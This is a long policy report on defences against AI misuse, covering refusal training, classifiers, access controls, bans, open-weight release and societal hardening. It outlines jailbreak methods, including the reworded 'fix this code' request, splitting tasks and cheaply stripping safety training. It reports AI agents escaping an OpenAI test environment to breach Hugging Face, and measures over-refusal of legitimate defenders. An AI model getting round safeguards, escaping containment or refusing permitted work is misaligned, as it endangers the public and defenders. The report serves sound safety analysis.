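# Model refusals and societal hardening as layers of defence against AI misuse

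## The layers of defence against AI misuse and the case for combining them

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as fraud, a cyberattack or an attempt at a biological weapon. The term excludes AI systems that pursue harmful aims of their own, which need different remedies. AI developers defend against misuse by training their models to refuse dangerous requests and deciding who may use the strongest ones. Outside the AI companies, software makers, hospitals, DNA manufacturers and governments can make attacks fail or do less damage. This is called societal hardening, though many writers prefer "resilience" or "adaptation". A common view in AI policy is that the two kinds of defence should be combined, so that restrictions on models hold back misuse for a time while society prepares.

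### One exploit, followed through the layers

Suppose a criminal knows of a flaw in a web browser and wants a language model to write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access to a system. He starts with a closed model, which runs on its developer's computers and which customers can reach only through an interface the developer controls.

Developers use refusal training to teach a model to decline direct requests for harmful help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, describes two common methods. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of refusals until it imitates them, or they can collect pairs of answers, one harmful and one harmless, and train the model to favour the harmless one. Either way the refusal is a learned habit, and users can often get round it with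 a jailbreak, such as a role-play or a puzzle whose solution is the forbidden answer.

If a jailbreak works, the answer still has to get past a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads the request, the draft answer or both and estimates the chance of harm. Some classifiers are themselves language models. Others are small "probes" that read the main model's internal activity and need very little computing power. When the estimate is high, the developer's system can end the chat, insert an instruction to refuse, or switch the user to a weaker model.

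Access controls restrict what a customer can use based on who they are rather than on the prompt. A developer can reserve its best hacking capabilities for people who have proved their identity and explained their purpose, much as banks vet new clients. It can also release a weak version before the full one, and ban accounts. The criminal, using a new anonymous account, may never reach the model he needs. He might then split the job into small requests that each look innocent. To catch this, the developer's staff and software can monitor a user's past conversations, and those of many users together, for patterns that no single prompt reveals. A very capable criminal could bypass all these defences by stealing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so Shah and colleagues also count securing the weights as a defence against misuse.

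Even if an attacker gets an exploit, it does nothing if the browser's maker has fixed the flaw and the victim has installed the update. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts such defences by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help with recovery, or adapt so that the next one does less harm. Patches and multi-factor authentication make a break-in less likely. A segmented network stops an intruder on one machine from reaching the rest. Offline backups let a company rebuild its systems without paying a ransom, and incident reports share what it learned with other defenders. The report found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-enabled attacks, and its examples come from older dangers.

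The criminal can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, run and modify. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such a release weakens the developer's layers of defence. The developer can no longer see how people use the model or trace abuse to its source, and anyone with the skill can fine-tune the safety training away and pass the result on. The developer also cannot recall an open model, though it can open a closed one later.

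Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which confines the risk mostly to well-resourced actors. The barrier looks lower for exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing, though that cost presumably leaves out the researchers' skill in setting up the experiment.

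### Why changing the model is not enough

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give three reasons why safer models alone will not do.

AI models become harder to control as more people become able to build them. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used. A government that wanted to police a fixed level of capability would have to monitor ever smaller firms and eventually private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues think such monitoring is impractical and undesirable.

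Safeguards also fail, and some developers leave them out. Mistral, a French company, released some of its model weights without safeguards so that users could set up their own moderation. Small teams with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply, and weights leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after the company began offering the model to researchers on request.

The last reason is that restrictions also affect legitimate users. A developer that removes virology knowledge from a model to hinder a bioterrorist also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease.

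They propose adding adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. They describe a causal chain with five links: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider impact. Refusal training and access controls act on the first two links. The definition treats the capability and its diffusion as given because adaptation acts on the other three links, with a type of measure for each.

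Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick particular employees into giving up access to a company's systems. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its staff's names and contact details, and the state can make punishment likely. *Defence* is meant to make the emails fail once they are sent, through staff training, warning tools and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. *Remedy* reduces the damage after the criminal gets in, for instance because the company has planted false documents among the real ones. In the case of the browser exploit, the patch is defence and the offline backup is remedy.

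*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, offers the fall in road deaths as a precedent. Seatbelts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving helped deaths begin to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising. This is decent evidence that adaptation can work, but it is much less reassuring about how quickly it happens, because cars had by then been killing people for more than half a century.

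### Nonproliferation and the adaptation buffer

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focus instead on limiting what terrorists can do. They argue that governments must do this because terrorists, unlike states, are too unpredictable to deter with threats. They call the approach nonproliferation and borrow it from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Under "compute security", governments would track advanced AI chips the way they track enriched uranium. "Information security" would keep the weights of the strongest models from thieves and leakers, and they also want an international agreement against publishing any model that matches an expert virologist. "AI security" covers refusal training, filters and identity checks, which are the first layers a criminal meets.

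In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts nonproliferation advocates' account of the danger but rejects their remedy, at least in the long term. She distinguishes two targets for policy. The first is the frontier, meaning the best model at any given time. Building it keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can afford to, and controls on chips have some effect. The second is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. This may be enormously expensive to achieve at first, but the cost of reproducing it then drops fast. Misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best in the world.

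If the cost of training GPT-3 kept falling tenfold every two years, $4.6 million would become $4,600 after six years. Two prices are weak evidence of a trend, though, and Mosaic's figure was a seller's claim. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in this way. Inspectors could start with the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

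Some advocates of open release stop there and conclude that nobody should bother. Toner thinks this leaves the original danger untouched. She proposes to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She draws it as a diagram, but the condition for success is easy to write down. Let *t*₁ be the date when a dangerous capability can be clearly foreseen, *t*₂ the date when it is widely available, and *H* the time that hardening takes. Society is ready if

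*t*₂ − *t*₁ ≥ *H*.

Delay makes *t*₂ later, and Toner supports modest delay, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Society can also make *t*₁ earlier through better forecasting. She took OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats as a sign that the buffer for that capability had already begun. She has in mind large, mostly unglamorous preparations: training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and building vaccine capacity.

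Toner and Hendrycks and colleagues are closer than her title suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues end their chapter by granting that nonproliferation is no permanent solution and that it "gives time for policymakers to increase societal resilience", which is roughly the view under examination here. They still disagree with Toner about how to divide the effort. Their chapter is mostly about controls, with one paragraph on resilience, whereas Toner would put most of the effort into resilience.

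She does not promise that her approach will work. AI might advance so quickly that several new threats arrive at once. Infrastructure operators might be very hard to persuade to act. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case *t*₂ would arrive overnight without a new release.

Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, raises a more awkward objection about *H*. Defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power and can check their software before they ship it, so he thinks they have more to gain from strong models. Attackers have reason to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them, and can use open ones that trail by a few months. If he is right, withholding a capability from everyone slows the defenders who are supposed to use the delay. Saxe objects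 to restricted access but would keep monitoring and abuse detection on closed models, so his argument is compatible with much of the layered scheme.

### Layers that fail together

Safety engineers call the general approach defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) traces its use, under various names, through nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity. In the best-known illustration, by the psychologist James Reason, each protection is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

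Google DeepMind's plan counts societal defences as part of the stack, though with some ambivalence. The paper's short abstract describes the misuse strategy as keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, and lists only security, access restrictions, monitoring and model safety as means. The longer treatment adds "societal readiness" as a separate mitigation, meant to ensure that even a bad actor who has obtained the capability cannot cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues define it narrowly, as the use of AI to harden society. Their examples include rapid patching of critical infrastructure and detecting new pandemics in wastewater, but not stockpiles or backups. They also expect the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous to shift as society's infrastructure adapts. Tse and colleagues' framework similarly includes societal resilience as one of four factors that determine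 how much risk a release carries.

Outside the companies, the emphasis has moved further towards societal resilience. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, made it a fourth pillar of their research agenda, arguing that growing numbers of incidents show prevention alone is not enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on open-weight models, adds that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI at its source.

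How much protection a stack of layers gives depends on whether the layers fail independently. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended "multiple independent and overlapping layers". If layer *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten layers that each fail a tenth of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion cases. If the layers always fail on the same occasions, they all fail in one case in ten, which is worse than a single layer that fails once in a hundred. The paper is about ways to give AI systems safe goals, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse.

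In practice, layers of defence rarely fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Different AI models also tend to make the same errors. In one study of twelve models, a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. Shah and colleagues claim only "somewhat decorrelated failure modes" for their various ways of detecting misuse, and note that research combining such techniques had not measured the benefit. Attackers make the problem worse because they look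 for weaknesses that all the layers share.

Open weights are the extreme case of layers failing together. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training, the classifier, access controls and monitoring each let through one attempt in ten. If they were independent, one attempt in ten thousand would get past all four. But a criminal who downloads an equally capable open model and strips out its refusals gets past all four every time. Hardening, such as a patched browser, remains in place when this happens, which is the main reason to combine it with restrictions on models.

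Model refusals and societal hardening are not necessarily complements, meaning that more of one may not raise the benefit of adding the other. If Saxe is right, tight restrictions could even slow hardening. The case for combining them therefore depends on whether defenders use the time before open-weight models catch up, given that Casper and colleagues put those models only three to twelve months behind the frontier. It also depends on how much protection refusals and access controls still provide once an open-weight model matches the closed one on the capability an attacker needs.

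## What refusal training and filters stop, and what survives the release of weights

A developer's safeguards can be useful without stopping every attacker. They work if few attackers get through, and if those who do lose time and get worse answers than a legitimate user would. Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the others. For example, a filter might stop 99 attackers in 100 but still let the last one get an answer as good as a legitimate user's.

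### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. During this stage, called pretraining, it learns virology and computer security along with other subjects, but it develops no particular tendency to refuse requests. If someone asks it how to make a poison, it produces a likely continuation of the text, which may well be an answer.

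Refusal training comes afterwards. The developer collects harmful requests and pairs each request *x* with a suitable refusal *y*. A program computes how likely the model was to produce that refusal, token by token, and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

*L* is large when the model assigns the refusal a low probability and falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. Developers also mix in harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, so that the model does not learn to refuse every request containing the word "kill".

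After many such examples, the model also refuses requests it was not trained on. The training rewards a different reply but includes no step that removes knowledge, so the chemistry behind the old reply mostly remains in the model's weights.

Trained refusal depends heavily on how a request is worded. In a 2026 pilot described in *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each prompt was a single question, with no jailbreak and no second try. The testers gave the requests an openly harmful purpose, a research purpose or no stated purpose. Changing the purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same.

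The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. This is roughly what one would expect if they had learned only how refusals begin. The models refused around 80% of questions about explosives but, according to the German broadcaster DW's report on the same results, only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms.

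Almost a third of all responses in the pilot gave meaningful help with an attack. That figure reflects the choice of models as much as the behaviour of those people actually use. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, some of them small, and two had had their safety training deliberately removed. If every model answered the same number of prompts, those two alone would add about seven percentage points to the average compliance rate. On the other hand, single questions are an easy test for a model to pass, because real attackers rephrase and try again. The safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so good refusals are possible in both closed and open-weight models.

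### Filters around the model

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes in unusual detail the classifiers that back up Claude Fable 5's trained refusals. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected organisations for defensive work. The safeguards were therefore almost the only thing preventing the public from using Mythos's hacking capabilities.

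When a classifier's estimate of harm passes a set threshold, Anthropic's system stops Fable 5 from answering, notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more innocent people. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's threshold low, so the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the "safety margin".

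The margin also reduces the harm from jailbreaks. A trick that gets slightly past the classifier only lets through requests that were probably harmless anyway, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic suspended both models and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure is a good result against one known technique, but it gives little indication of how well the classifier will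 block new ones.

Anthropic considers the Amazon finding a minor jailbreak because every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company is judging its own product, but anyone with access to those models could check the claim.

Anthropic took a similar approach to biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting its "constitution", the written rules that separate permitted from blocked content, to allow more benign uses. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

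### How much effort it takes to get through

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a red team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team's leader, Xander Davies, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time the team needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. This is presumably the comparison behind the 40-fold difference in expert effort in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The team still broke every system it tested.

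Davies also found that extracting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Differences in models' general capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well they held up. Strong safeguards seem to depend more on developers' work on them than on how capable the model is.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The seven-hour case involved a different model and topic, so the two figures do not show that progress had stalled. Six hours is not long for a determined attacker, but few people have the skills of a government red team. The delay gives much less protection if someone with those skills publishes the result.

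Fable 5 seems to have resisted jailbreaking for longer. Testers from Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total on it before launch, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards. It also suspects that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, and accepts that narrower ones work on every safeguard in the industry.

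For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models. It then estimated what an attacker with the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimated cost was $58 across all domains and $24 for cyber alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

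These estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so a model that passed its tests could still fail against other attacks. But a spread of more than a hundredfold is too large for these details to explain. An attacker can choose which model to try, so Fable 5's safeguards protect the public only from what Fable 5 can do and Grok 4.5 cannot.

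The security company Gray Swan publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. Gemini's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%.

A low success rate per attempt protects much less if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker reaches slightly better than even odds after twelve attempts if *p* is 5.7%, and after fifty if *p* is 1.4%.

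### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring and bans are meant to stop people from making those fifty attempts. The developer's systems count how many times a classifier flags conversations from each account. When an account has enough flags, a person or another model reads the conversations in context. The developer can then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. Because this review happens after the conversation, it can be slower and more thorough than a classifier that has to respond at once.

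A single flag is poor evidence of malicious intent. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a classifier that catches every malicious request but also flags 1% of innocent ones will flag about a hundred innocent requests for each malicious one. A developer that banned people on the first flag would mostly ban innocent users, so it has to look for patterns.

Even an unreliable ban helps considerably. Let *b* be the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

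*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% for *p* and an invented 10% for *b*, this comes to about 12%, whereas without bans he would eventually get through. If he can open five accounts, his chance rises to nearly half, so bans work well only if new accounts are hard to get. Real attempts are also not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and an unskilled one may repeat something that never works.

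Flags and bans do little against an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking requests. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), Brown and colleagues found that this is an effective way to misuse a strong model. The countermeasure is to judge a series of requests together, but that requires a record of who asked for what, which only the operator of a hosted model has.

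### Whether the answer helps the attacker

Most jailbreak tests record only whether the model complied, but an answer does not necessarily help the person who gets it. These tests do not measure what researchers call "uplift", the difference between what a person can do with a model's help and what they could have done without it.

Brown and colleagues argue that such tests cannot measure uplift because their questions are too easy. If a weaker open-weight model can answer a question just as well, an attacker gains nothing by extracting the answer from a closed model, so blocking it prevents nothing. A useful test question is one that the strong model can answer but normally refuses to, and that weaker open models get wrong. They built two sets of such questions, but any such set goes out of date as open models improve.

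Tech Against Terrorism tried to set its own baseline by running web searches equivalent to each prompt, gathering what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and grading the difference. By that measure, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on. The count of 15 is a modest finding, since it does not show how often the models gave such answers. Researchers at Moonshot, a group that studies violent extremism, told DW that much of this material is already online and that it is unclear whether getting it from a model makes a real difference. *Guardrails Under Test* argues, however, that many small bits of help, along with encouragement, can add up over a long conversation. That is plausible, but the test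 used only single questions, so it cannot show this effect.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks uses existing tools as a baseline, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to them gets a zero however well it works. Assessors score four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level afterwards but cannot lower it.

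Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak now scores zero, even though the model behaves the same way, because every scanner detects the flaw. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November.

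This is a sensible way to grade jailbreaks, but by the same standard, a closed model's filters become less useful as the best freely available model improves, because attackers can get more of the blocked material elsewhere.

### Why cyber requests are harder to sort

Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a biological virus spread more easily, and many of them work in a fairly small number of laboratories. Programmers, however, routinely ask about software bugs, and a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, needs the same exploit as a criminal who wants to rob the company.

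Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. "Prohibited use" includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. "High-risk dual use" covers exploit development and penetration testing. Security professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 blocks it for everyone until Anthropic has better ways to identify them. Scanning public systems counts as "low-risk dual use". Fable 5 allows much of this but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin. Debugging, installing patches and analysing logs are "benign". In the high-risk category, Anthropic says, legitimate use differs from harmful use in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which a classifier can hardly determine from text alone.

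Finding vulnerabilities is even harder to classify. Anthropic wants defenders to find and fix ordinary flaws, but it also wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. It is often unclear whether a flaw belongs in that second group until someone has found it, and the group changes whenever another developer releases a better model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same difficulty when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine,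 with no criminal purpose stated. Its successor, GLM-5.3, built the Firefox exploits described earlier.

GLM-5.2 had evidently learned to refuse users who say they are criminals. This can help against careless criminals, but anyone competent enough to use an exploit can probably avoid mentioning criminal intent. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American evaluation which likewise found that guardrails did not stop Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from attempting exploit development.

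Biology is not entirely clear-cut either, as the weeks of rewriting at Anthropic suggest. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so they may have been less useful than they looked. Jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed, a small example of how safeguards can reduce the quality of what an attacker gets even when they fail to stop him.

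### What is left after release

Most safeguards are not included when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the classifiers and the systems that count flags run on the developer's servers. A developer can publish a classifier along with the model, but an attacker who runs his own copy has no reason to switch it on.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published an index in December 2026 that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The company tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces, with any filters running, and open-weight models on local machines without classifiers, because a motivated attacker would use them that way.

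Some monitoring can survive the release of weights if attackers cannot run the model themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most users have to rent access from a hosting company. That company could filter requests and close accounts much as a developer does. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this a logistical barrier and points out that it disappears as soon as one host, perhaps in a country with lax rules, offers a version without safeguards to anyone who opens an account.

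Refusal training stays in a model's weights after release, but its strength varies between models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on it unchanged. GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks much better. According to Davies, open-weight models were generally 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

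All these tests left the model's safety training in place, but an attacker who has the weights can remove it. CAISI calls its own results a lower bound for this reason. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that cutting the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1% has cost less than $200. Large open models have lost their guardrails within days of release, and one demonstration removed them from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the two models with their guardrails removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

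Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model can make it worse at its work, and the outcome is less certain for the largest models. But only one person has to do it well, because stripped versions circulate on the same public sites as the originals. Later users can download them for free without knowing how to remove safeguards. A jailbreak of a closed model, by contrast, lasts only until the developer notices and blocks it.

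### Taking the knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to leave that knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this for biological weapons in their 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with documents related to dangerous biology filtered out. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

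The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to teach the knowledge back, as an attacker might. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times better than existing protections added after pretraining. Those protections include "unlearning" methods, which are meant to suppress knowledge a model already has, but further training can quickly undo them.

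An attacker can remove refusals just by changing how the model responds to requests, but to undo the filtering of training data he has to find the missing material and train the model on it at some length. This takes computing power and enough expertise to know what is missing.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right papers, or who connects the model to a search tool, therefore recovers much of what the filter removed. Adding another safeguard to the filtering helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering therefore protects best against novices who do not know what to look for.

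It is also unclear how well filtering works on larger models. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is tiny beside Kimi K3 and would not be much use in a laboratory even without filtering. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so a few documents that slip through the filter could matter more, and a model that reasons well might work out some missing facts from the ordinary biology it still knows. *Beyond Data Filtering*, also from 2025, by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, addresses the problem of missed documents. Its method steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into specific parameters, which the developer then deletes. When the training data contained labelling errors, this removed the knowledge with less harm to other abilities than filtering caused. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. The experiments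 used small models and removed ordinary biology of the kind found in Wikipedia.

*Guardrails Under Test* says that no developer of open-weight models has publicly and convincingly shown a refusal that attackers cannot remove without ruining the model. Data filtering comes closest for biology, because much of the danger there lies in specialised facts that most users never need. Filtering is much less suited to exploits, because a model that can fix memory errors in a browser can usually find them too. A developer that filtered out the knowledge needed for hacking would produce a model that few programmers wanted.

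## How access controls let defenders use a capability first

The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026 consisted largely of asking the model to fix some code. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, read the Amazon researchers' paper after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes how the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they wrote "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the repairs. A script that tests a repair usually has to trigger the flaw, so it also shows how to attack a machine that lacks the repair.

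Moussouris concludes that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If she is right, a developer that wants to help defenders but not attackers needs to know who is asking.

### What over-refusal costs defenders

Over-refusal is when a model declines legitimate requests. The most detailed measurement of how it affects defenders comes from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of students protect live computer systems from professional hackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 single-question conversations from the contest, involving three models. All the students were authorised defenders, so every refusal was a mistake. The researchers used software to search the replies for typical phrases and counted flat refusals, deflections such as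 advice to consult a professional, and answers too generic to use.

By this measure, the models refused 12.2% of requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a machine before an attacker finds them, and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware. No model refused to help with reading logs, which involves few attack-related terms. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

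Models refused students more often when they said they were authorised (21.8% of prompts) than when they did not (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers often make the same claim in jailbreaks, so the models may have learned to distrust it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The published rates imply that only about 140 prompts contained such a claim, and only about ten combined it with an attack-related word, the group with the highest refusal rate (50%). When the researchers removed the claim from the refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, models' answers vary somewhat at random, so a few of those prompts would probably have been answered on a second try even with the wording unchanged.

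The paper and its publicity define the headline figure of 12.2% slightly differently. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes it as outright refusals only, but the paper's method section also includes deflections and generic answers.

All three models date from 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about Fable 5 or GPT-6. Developers have since built more precise classifiers, but they have also widened their safety margins as models became better at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates in August 2026, but gives no figure. Refusal rates also don't measure how much time users lose to each refusal. A student can rephrase the question and try again, but an automated agent may fail at the task.

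### The Hugging Face intrusion

A case from July 2026 gives some idea of the drawbacks in an emergency. Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first submitted its logs to leading models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Staff then switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini,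 2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused "a large part of that work", so presumably they did some of it.

The intruders were AI agents that had escaped from an isolated test environment during an OpenAI evaluation, while trying to do well on a hacking benchmark. No human attacker was involved, so the case is not an example of misuse. But the defenders would have had the same trouble with logs left by a criminal, which is why people on several sides of the argument have cited it as evidence.

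In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng treats Hugging Face's switch to an open model as a clear demonstration that open models make cyber defence easier. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty" and adds that most organisations could not have done what Hugging Face did. Hugging Face hosts open models as its business and had the staff and hardware to switch at short notice.

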